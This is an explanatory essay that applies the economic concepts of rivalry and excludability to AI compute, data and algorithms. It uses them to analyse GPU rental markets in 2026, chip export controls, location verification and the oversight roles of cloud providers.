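# Rivalry and Excludability of Compute, Data and Algorithms, and What They Mean for AI Governance

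## What rivalry and excludability mean

Economists sort goods by rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. AI inputs differ sharply in rivalry. Two laboratories can train models on the same dataset at the same time, but they cannot both use the same chip for the same hour. Governments already make policy around chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists export controls on computing hardware, public investment in producing it, and subsidised access for users outside the big technology companies. Judging how far the difference in rivalry supports such policies requires clear definitions, because people often confuse rivalry and excludability with each other and with scarcity.

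A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives the example that if Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it, but Sally's enjoyment of a Bruckner symphony takes nothing from Bob's. Economists now call goods like the symphony non-rival. The entry also quotes the classic description of them from 1954, when the economist Paul Samuelson wrote that each person's consumption of such a good "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption".

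A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it at reasonable cost. A landowner can fence a field, but a householder who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990), a paper on the sources of economic growth, gives the example of a parking space at a shopping centre. The space is rival because two cars cannot use it at once, but it is not excludable in practice because guarding it would cost more than it is worth.

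Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good:

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema |
| **Hard to exclude others from** | Common-pool resource: fish in the sea | Public good: a streetlight |

Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* shows that several people built this scheme over two decades, although textbooks tend to credit it to Samuelson. James Buchanan worked out the theory of clubs in 1965. Richard Musgrave, a specialist in public finance, was the first to define public goods by both properties, in a paper presented in 1966 and published in 1969. He and Peggy Musgrave drew the first two-by-two table in a 1973 textbook. In 1977, Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources and filled the table with examples.

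A good is "public" in this scheme if it is non-rival and non-excludable, regardless of who owns it. Cole and McGinnis, in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, warn that people persistently confuse a kind of good with the institutions that manage it. An hour on a government's chip is a private good in the table's sense, because one user's work fills it and the operator can turn anyone away. Software that a company gives away to everyone is a public good, or close to one.

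Samuelson and Musgrave disagreed for years about which property matters more. Musgrave at first stressed exclusion, arguing that a market can supply a good if the seller can exclude people who don't pay. Samuelson replied, in an unpublished 1959 draft that Desmarais-Tremblay quotes, that the question is whether excluding one person leaves more for others. Keeping bread from one person does leave more for others, while a toll on an empty road only keeps drivers off. By 1971 Musgrave had accepted Samuelson's view, at least for goods that have both properties.

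Samuelson's question also applies to AI. Refusing a laboratory an hour on a chip lets someone else use that hour, but refusing it a copy of a dataset makes nothing available to anyone else. Withholding the data is therefore a pure loss unless there is a separate reason for it, such as rewarding whoever collected the data or keeping a dangerous capability from spreading.

### Excludability can change

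Romer calls rivalry a purely technological attribute, while excludability depends on both technology and the legal system. A legislature can make a computer program's code more excludable by forbidding copying, and the owner can do so by encrypting it. Neither step makes the code rival, because the same code could still run on a million machines at once.

A good can therefore move between rows of the table. Radio broadcasts used to be open to anyone with a receiver, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, until digital technology let broadcasters shut listeners out. Cars count as private goods partly because locks are cheap and the state prosecutes theft. If locks became very expensive, or the police stopped pursuing thieves, it would be hard to exclude others from cars, even if the cars themselves stayed the same. Secrecy can make information excludable too, but an owner who wants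 to keep a method secret has to guard the machines, vet the staff and forgo some outside help. Owners and governments have to spend money to keep others out, and they can run out of it or make a mistake. Such a mistake is harder to undo with information than with land, because a landowner can evict a trespasser but nobody can reliably recall a file once strangers have copied it.

Rivalry changes less than excludability, but it isn't fixed either. A cinema screening is non-rival until the seats fill up, and an uncrowded road becomes rival at rush hour. Romer concedes that non-rivalry is an idealisation even for designs, since a design has to be stored on paper or a disk, which is rival. The idealisation is reasonable because copying a design costs very little compared with creating it. Skills, however, are rival, because teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first,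 and a person who can add cannot be in two places at once. By this reasoning, a written method for training a model is non-rival, while the engineer who knows how to make it work is rival.

### Scarcity and competitive value

A good is scarce when there isn't enough for everyone who would take it for free. Scarcity depends on total supply and demand, while rivalry depends on whether one person's use of a unit prevents someone else from using it. If new factories made enough chips for everyone, chips would no longer be scarce, but they would still be rival because two users could not have the same hour on the same chip.

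Non-rival goods can also be hard to get. If one archive holds the only copy of a text, people go without it, even though a single scan would supply them all. Fixing that shortage takes only permission to copy, while a shortage of chips requires more production or a rule about who goes first.

Competitive value, the advantage a holder gets because others lack the thing, is easy to mistake for rivalry. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train models at half the usual cost, and a competitor learns the method. The first laboratory can no longer undercut the competitor and may lose most of the profit it expected, which could be a very large loss. But the method is non-rival, because the competitor's use of it doesn't stop the first laboratory from training models at half its former cost. If a second user takes a chip-hour, by contrast, the first user can't use it, so chip-hours are rival.

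A company that refuses to publish its methods may be right that publication would hurt its business. That harm gives it a motive to exclude others but does not make the methods rival.

### Why ideas need exclusion or public money

Romer's paper gives the standard argument for why a firm's loss of competitive value has consequences beyond that firm. It divides the inputs to production into rival ones, X, such as factories, machines and working hours, and non-rival ones, A, such as designs. Output is then F(A, X).

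The paper's example is a maker of disk drives. Engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers then turns out 100,000 drives a year. That comes to 2 million megabytes of storage (the paper prints "2 trillion megabytes", evidently a slip for bytes). To double its output, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers. It does not need a second design, because both factories can use the first one. In symbols, for any multiple λ:

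F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

Now suppose that 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive, which the same factory could build just as easily. A firm that doubles the design work along with the factories and workers makes 200,000 of the larger drives, or 6 million megabytes. It has doubled every input and tripled its output. Whenever better designs raise output, the same thing happens to some degree, so for λ greater than 1:

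F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

The difficulty comes when the firm has to pay for its inputs. Under perfect competition no firm can set its own price, and each input earns its marginal product, meaning the extra output that one more unit of it brings. For the rival inputs this is ∂F/∂X. Differentiating the first equation with respect to λ, and then setting λ to 1, gives:

F(A, X) = X · ∂F/∂X

The right-hand side is the total payment to the rival inputs. It equals the firm's entire output, so nothing is left to pay for the design, A. If the firm also paid for A at its marginal product, it would owe a further A · ∂F/∂A and make a loss.

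Suppose a firm's output is F = AX, where A is the design's 20 megabytes per drive and X is the capacity to build 100,000 drives. Capacity for one more drive adds 20 megabytes of output, so paying the rival inputs at that rate takes 20 × 100,000, or 2 million megabytes, which is the firm's entire output. One more megabyte per drive adds 100,000 megabytes of output, so paying for the design at that rate would take another 2 million, bringing the total to twice what the firm produces.

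If competitors could copy the design freely, they would push the price of drives down to the cost of making one more, and the firm that paid the engineers could never recover their wages. A firm that expects this will not hire them. The firm therefore needs either to exclude others, through a patent, a secret or copy protection, for long enough to charge more than the marginal cost, or to get money from outside the market.

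Voluntary contributions will usually not supply that money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of two people who each value a radio station at 100. The station costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But if only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so the station never goes on air. This free-rider problem is the usual argument for funding public goods through taxes.

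Some economists had tried to resolve the dilemma by suggesting that firms might finance research from the unusually high returns on scarce inputs. Romer answers that those returns are payment for the inputs themselves, and that the owners could earn them elsewhere. For example, an AI laboratory that owns many scarce chips can spend its earnings from them on research, but it would do better to rent the chips out and skip the research, unless the research gives it something that its competitors lack.

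The argument assumes that X lists every rival input, and it concerns research that people do for profit; a scientist on a government grant may publish everything and still get paid. It also doesn't establish how much exclusion is enough. More exclusion strengthens the incentive to invent, but by Samuelson's reasoning it also turns away more users who would have cost nothing to serve. I expect most disputes about secrecy and open release in AI to be mainly about that trade-off in some form, with safety as a further consideration.

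### Data, algorithms and compute

The usual list of AI's ingredients comes from *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), a paper for policymakers by Ben Buchanan (not the Buchanan of club theory), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper summarises the list in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

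CSET's *Glossary* defines machine learning as techniques by which a computer system learns a task from patterns in data instead of following explicit instructions. For example, a US Postal Service system learned to read handwritten zip codes from images of digits paired with the typed numbers. Most recent systems use neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units that pass signals of varying strength to one another.

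Training makes a model from data by adjusting the model's internal numbers. The resulting numbers, called model weights, are stored in a file, and this file is the trained model. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone may download. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question.

Here, an algorithm means a method for building, training and running models, or the code for that method. Buchanan uses the word more loosely and describes GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, as an algorithm with about 175 billion learned parameters, or weights. It is useful to distinguish the method from the weights because a company can publish one and withhold the other.

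Compute is the computing work that AI requires. It comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. Customers rent computing time by the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator available for one hour. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. An accelerator that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

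The development of GPT-3 shows how AI inputs differ in rivalry. According to CSET, its engineers gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them down to around 540 gigabytes, and trained the model for days on high-performance computers. Any number of other laboratories could have used the same text and method in the same week, but not the same accelerator-hours. Sastry and colleagues also list human skill as an input, which is rival because, like the ability to add, it is tied to a particular person.

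Data and algorithms are thus non-rival, and the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built a formal model of data on that property. Whether data and algorithms are excludable is less obvious. Sastry and colleagues call data, algorithms and trained models "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods" and infer that they are inherently hard to control, which is part of their case for governing AI through compute instead. Non-rivalry alone does not support that inference. One copy of a non-rival good can serve everyone, but whether everyone can obtain a copy depends on excludability. A company that keeps its model weights on well-guarded servers, for example, owns a non-rival good that outsiders cannot copy.

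## Why accelerator time is rival

An accelerator lasts for years, but its unused hours cannot be saved for later. In economists' terms, the chip is a stock and the hours it supplies are a flow. An accelerator that runs around the clock supplies 8,760 accelerator-hours a year. If it sits idle for a day, it cannot run faster the next day to make up the lost time.

Nvidia's H100 chip went on sale in September 2022. Four years later, customers were paying $3.28 an hour to rent one, according to the South Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Unlike the chip, an hour of its time can't be kept for later. Customers on long contracts keep paying when they pause training, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, and some start-ups now resell the hours they would otherwise lose.

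The rental market prices accelerators by the hour of use. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes indexes for several Nvidia chips, all in dollars per GPU-hour. Two laboratories can share one chip by renting different hours, while someone who buys the chip controls every hour it will supply.

### How far users can share a chip

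Accelerator time is rival because a chip can complete only so many operations per second, and its memory can hold and deliver only so much data. Operators have several ways to share a chip among users.

With time-slicing, the chip switches rapidly between jobs. Two equally demanding jobs each get about half the chip, minus a little time lost in switching. With partitioning, the operator divides the chip into parts that run jobs side by side, each with its own share of the memory and circuits. An H100 can be split into as many as seven parts. Both techniques help when a job is too small to fill a chip, but neither adds capacity.

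Batching raises throughput, sometimes enormously. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights from memory. If many users are waiting, one reading of the weights can serve them all. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, calculates how much batching can raise throughput. Its example is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

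The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one reading takes about 0.87 milliseconds. A thousand output tokens need a thousand readings, or about 869 milliseconds with some small extras, however many users share them. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds for reading the stored record of that user's own text, and about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The rack can read and calculate at the same time, so a batch of B users takes as long as the slower of the two:

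t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

Since each user receives 1,000 tokens in that time, the formula gives these speeds:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 200 | 1,030 | 206,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 380 | 667,000 |

The rack is close to non-rival when it is lightly loaded and becomes fully rival at 870 users, when its arithmetic circuits are full. Going from 100 users to 200 slows each of them by only 5%. The 101st user gets almost 1,090 tokens a second, while the other hundred together lose about 60. Past 870, the others lose exactly as much as each new user gains, so going from 870 users to 1,740 halves everyone's speed.

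How many users the hardware can serve before it fills up depends on the work. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of programs that write code, Epoch AI puts the limit at about 130 users instead of 870. Engineers can raise throughput by 1.6 to 2 times with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. But this gives the circuits more arithmetic to do each time the model's weights are read from memory, so they fill up with fewer users.

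These are idealised figures. After adding speculative decoding and calibrating the model against 111 benchmark runs, Epoch AI estimated that the rack could produce about 400,000 tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second each, the minimum Epoch AI assumes, the rack can serve about 11,000 people at once. Any additional user must wait or slow the others below that minimum.

Higher throughput does not guarantee spare capacity either. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200, could produce 30 times as many tokens a second on leading models as the previous generation had a year before. One-year rents for the older H100 still rose 40% from their low in October 2025, so customers evidently found uses for the extra tokens.

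### Training a model and copying it

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s. Nvidia rates the chip at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic (the figure in its advertising is twice as high, but applies only when the chip can skip zeros). No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the run takes:

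10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

That comes to 70 million accelerator-hours. At 30% utilisation the run would take 39 days and 94 million accelerator-hours, and at 50% it would take 23 days and 56 million.

In mid-October 2026, one index of actual deals put the price of renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At those rates, the run would cost $190 million to $250 million. The true price would probably be higher, because the run needs all 100,000 chips in one closely connected cluster. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out accelerators, said in late November that such clusters were getting more expensive, while deployments of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental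 Price Rises*, 2026).

Suppose the finished weights fill a one-terabyte file. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a 10-gigabit-per-second link copies the file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The network capacity and disk space cost almost nothing compared with the training.

A second laboratory training its own model would need another 70 million accelerator-hours. If it had to use the same chips, it could wait 29 days for the first run to finish, or the two laboratories could split the cluster and each take 58 days. Those chips cannot finish both models in 29 days. The second laboratory could look for chips elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's AI computing power in May was equal to about 20 million H100s, 200 times what the run needs. But whoever supplies those hours has to withhold them from somebody else or take them from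 idle machines.

### Idle machines, shared clusters and new factories

If half a cluster is idle overnight, a student can use one of its chips without depriving anyone. The chip is still rival, but a second student can use another idle one. Once the cluster is full, one student's use of a chip can keep another from getting one.

Providers of AI services manage the shortage of accelerator time by shifting use to less busy hours. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times. The blogger Alderson linked the shortage to Claude's poor reliability in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's status page showed 98.92% uptime for its main site over 30 days. That is nearly eight hours of downtime, although software faults could account for some of it.

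A laboratory also cannot assemble a large training run out of scattered idle hours. SpaceX owned the Colossus 1 data centre but had trouble linking it to its other sites because of mismatched chips and connection delays. It rented the whole facility to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The same hours were worth far more to a tenant that could use the site without linking it to others, and SpaceX had to give up those hours for the tenant to use them.

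Suppose a university has a shared cluster of 100 accelerators, which supplies 16,800 accelerator-hours a week, and lets 20 research groups use it for free. A group that submits a 1,000-hour experiment of doubtful value pays nothing, while the other groups wait longer for their results. Every group has the same incentive, so the queue fills with work that nobody would have paid for. The cluster behaves like a fishery, the textbook common-pool resource, even though the university could easily deny groups access.

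If the university gives each group a quota of 840 hours a week, a group that wastes hours wastes only its own. The quota changes the rules of access, but the chips are just as rival as before. Cole and McGinnis warn against confusing the rules of access with the kind of good. Quotas can also waste hours, because any hours a group doesn't use that week are lost unless the university lends them to another group.

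Manufacturers can build more chips in the long run, but time on each new chip is still rival. JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to The Information, a technology news site, as quoted in Parekh (2026), *AI*.

When a seller refuses a customer, the effect on other buyers depends on whether supply has time to adjust. This month's stock of chips is fixed, so every chip that one buyer doesn't get is available to another. Over several years, losing a customer may also lead manufacturers to build fewer chips, and then the other buyers gain less than the excluded buyer loses. The more readily production responds, the less they gain. Sastry and colleagues call the supply chain "highly inelastic", meaning that output responds little to changes in price, which suggests that the remaining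 buyers would get most of the freed chips for some time.

### From shortage to falling rents in 2026

The accelerator rental market of 2026 is a useful test of these distinctions because it went from severe shortage to talk of a glut in less than a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. On-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and tenants who had some refused to give it up.

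Epoch AI's estimates from May suggested that accelerator time would become scarcer. It calculated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million output tokens a second for requests with 128,000 tokens of input and 20 billion for requests with 8,000. It estimated demand at current prices at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. That range is what software engineers would use if all those who work with AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple.

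The growth rates were more worrying than the levels. Supply was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing by a factor of about 10. At those rates, the ratio of supply to demand would fall by a factor of about three each year. For short requests, supply started at five times the highest estimate of demand, so demand would catch up in around a year and a half. For the longest requests, there might have been no spare supply to begin with.

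Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. The token counts combine large and small models, and small models need far less compute per token. If tokens grow tenfold, demand for accelerator-hours could therefore grow much less.

Rents did keep rising for another six months. Ornn, a company that runs a market in computing time, compiles an index from actual rental deals. It shows what happened to the B200, a Blackwell chip:

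| Date in 2026 | B200 rent per hour |
|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 |
| April | $4.95 |
| 7 September | $6.75 |
| 8 November (peak) | about $9.95 |
| Late November | $9.07 |

The first two figures come from Tunguz, a technology investor. The September figure comes from 정, who reports that firms unable to get newer chips were bidding up the old H100 as well. The last two come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a Chinese financial news report.

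SemiAnalysis told its clients in the last week of November that prices were falling. SpaceX had cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. This was roughly what its biggest customers already paid, so small customers no longer had to pay a premium to get chips. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older chip, and SpaceX was offering them to new customers at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53.

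The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also described "a sudden overhang of supply", and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said AI start-ups were trying to offload capacity. Demand had slowed too, at least among American businesses. Spending on tokens by customers of Ramp, which manages corporate spending, jumped 42% in July but grew only 1.5% over August and September combined. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, thinks many office tasks don't need a smarter model, so lower prices no longer bring in much new work. By mid-November, though, weekly spending was 12% higher than a month earlier.

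By late November the worst of the shortage seemed to have passed for small clusters and some types of chip, but there was no sign yet of a general surplus, so "glut" seems too strong a word. The B200 still cost nearly twice as much to rent as in April, and its rental price rose 4.7% in the week to 28 November, as EconoTimes reported in *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Musk says the average rent SpaceX charges for its chips is rising too, but he has a commercial interest in saying so.

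### What happened to the capacity Chinese customers lost

If accelerator time is rival, capacity that some customers give up should become available to others. In mid-November the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, as Stan reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). SemiAnalysis expected the rule to shift chips from South-East Asia to the United States, increasing US supply.

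That was still a forecast at the end of the month, because cloud providers with Chinese customers had 90 days to get a licence and many of those customers had not yet had to leave. Nvidia had meanwhile stopped shipping advanced servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Nvidia could supply those servers to buyers elsewhere, but the reports do not identify any that it had redirected.

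Much of the lost capacity did not exist yet. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a data-centre project in Malaysia, who said that up to half the future capacity that operators in the region had signed for "may not happen". Operators had reserved electricity for Chinese clients well before installing any chips. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but some of Aolani's bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit. If a project like that collapses, other customers can get the chips it would have bought, but they cannot use computing time in a data centre that was never built.

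The H200s that Anthropic gave up are a clearer case of rivalry. Within weeks of the peak in rents, SpaceX was advertising them for delivery in early 2027. It could offer them to someone else only because Anthropic was leaving.

### Why a glut does not make accelerator time non-rival

Accelerator time is still rival when it gets cheaper. Suppose 150 users each want one accelerator for the same hour, and the most they would pay ranges from $15.00 down to $0.10 in steps of 10 cents. If 100 accelerators are auctioned, the 100 highest bidders get them at about $5 each, which is just enough to keep out the 101st. If the owners add 30 more, the price falls to about $2, because they have to attract users who value the hour less. The other 20 users still go without, because each accelerator is already taken for that hour.

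But the 130 accelerators still serve only 130 of the 150 users. With 160, every user would get one and ten accelerators would be idle. Competition would then push the price down towards the cost of electricity and upkeep. Below that price, owners would do better to switch the machines off. Even then, each user would need a separate accelerator.

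## How people are excluded from chips and cloud computing

Two laboratories cannot use the same accelerator-hour, but this does not by itself exclude any particular user. Exclusion requires someone who can refuse access. A buyer needs a factory to make the chip, a company willing to sell it, and a building with enough electricity to run it, while a renter needs only an account with a cloud provider. Any of these suppliers can refuse a customer, and governments increasingly tell them when to do so.

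### Making and selling chips

Few companies can make an advanced accelerator. Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. TSMC prints the finest layers of circuitry with extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Buyers are easier to exclude when there are few sellers. ASML is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so a government that wants to keep them from a customer has to persuade only ASML. If twenty companies sold them, the government would have to persuade all twenty, because any one of them could supply the customer. The United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can forbid a sale between two companies in Asia.

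Nvidia has competitors in chip design. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which co-develops Google's TPU accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. But TSMC makes the TPUs too, so the growth of rival designs has done little to reduce control over chip manufacturing.

A customer whom Nvidia and TSMC both refuse can turn to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, but Huawei cannot supply many. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and says the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose estimates Feith cites, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the 6.89 million it expects for the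 United States.

Manufacturers cannot always tell who will end up with a chip. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It sets out the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make. If a designer without official approval orders an advanced chip, the factory must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS removed some of the ways to rebut this presumption for designers in countries that need a licence.

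Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers can refuse to sell to a buyer. BIS can also block sales, and has controlled exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Export rules have to specify which chips they cover, so sellers can design new chips that fall just outside them, as Nvidia did with the H20. China imported H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s before the United States required a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States lifted that restriction in July, and the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself.

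Ownership of the finished machines is concentrated as well. By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. About 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Ordinary American law therefore applies to most of the world's accelerators, even without export controls.

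### Possession and location

After delivery, whoever has the chip decides who uses it. The seller can refuse repairs and future orders, but cannot easily get the chip back. A government can seize it only within its own territory or with another government's help.

Rivalry makes a missing chip easier to notice than a stolen file, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, while a chip can be in only one place at a time. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's equipment came to about 86,000. Investigators can try to trace the difference of about 50,000, but the gap does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none reached China.

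Counting chips requires sending people to inspect them in person. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Commerce Department agents and Singapore's police checked Megaspeed's sites together in June 2025. The department had been investigating the company since 2024.

A chip could also help to establish its own location. In one proposed scheme, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, then:

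distance ≤ 300t ÷ 2 = 150t kilometres

If a chip's valid reply reaches a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip must be less than 750 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay a signal from a nearby chip. Honest owners would therefore need a trusted server fairly close by to prove where their chips are. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply, so the regulator has to decide how long to wait before sending an inspector.

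The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location, and would require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that chips have been diverted. In November 2026, ABC News still listed chip tracking among the proposals before the Senate. Nvidia has argued against building kill switches into chips, saying that hackers could use them too. This objection is weaker against a location check, which reports where a chip is but cannot disable it, although any added code that holds a secret key needs protection.

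Even a perfect location check would establish only where a chip is. If a data centre in Malaysia rents its chips to a company in China, the chips still pass the check because they stay in Malaysia.

### What a cloud provider can see and do

A cloud customer uploads code and data to the provider's machines, which run the code, and then downloads the results without handling the chips. A developer in Shanghai can train a model in Malaysia this way and download only the weights, which take minutes to copy.

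For years US export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS said so in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy H100 chips could generally rent thousands of them, provided it was not on a sanctions list and did not use them for a forbidden purpose.

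Renting out chips gives the supplier much more control than selling them. Nvidia cannot switch off a server that it sold last year, but a cloud provider can close a customer's account in minutes. The provider can also slow the customer's jobs, cap the number of chips, or refuse to renew the contract.

The provider knows who pays the bill, how many accelerators the customer has, and for how long. It can measure the electricity they draw and the traffic between them. Chips and hours alone put an upper limit on the work done. A customer that keeps 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, can perform at most:

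10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 40% utilisation the figure is about 10²⁵. Training also tends to look different from inference. A big training run keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks, exchanging a lot of data, while inference consists of many small jobs and is busiest when its users are awake.

A cloud provider usually does not know what a model is for. Customers who rent whole machines run their own software on them and may regard their data and code as trade secrets. The customer on the contract may also be renting for somebody else.

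*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) sets out four roles for cloud providers. As securers, providers protect AI systems and the machines they run on from theft and attack. As record keepers, they collect information on customers and large workloads that the government can request. As verifiers, they check whether customers are doing what they say. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can estimate how much compute a job used, and whether it was training or inference, largely from information they already have, without reading the customer's files.

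Record keeping is the easiest of the four because it requires little more than a good billing system. Verification is harder because a customer can split a project evenly among three providers, each of which sees only a third of it, so someone has to combine their records. A provider that enforces the rules strictly may lose business to one that doesn't, which is why Heim and colleagues stress international agreement.

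In January 2024, the US government proposed a record-keeping rule that would have required American cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. The rule would also have required them to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement was based on President Biden's AI order of October 2023. The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement.

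Customer checks have since returned in narrower forms. For instance, the January 2026 conditions for selling H200s to China, set out in the Federal Register, require the recipient to screen users to prevent unauthorised remote access. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a general scheme of customer checks even to enforce its existing controls, because it otherwise cannot know how Chinese users get around them.

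### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, closed much of the gap left by the 2009 opinion. A supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a country if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives certain foreign companies a significant amount of compute. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule just by not asking how the chips will be used.

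The rule applies to customers headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It also applies to customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places, so it covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, wherever its staff work. Without the parent test, a company could avoid the rule by registering an office abroad. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters have to check their customers' direct and indirect ownership.

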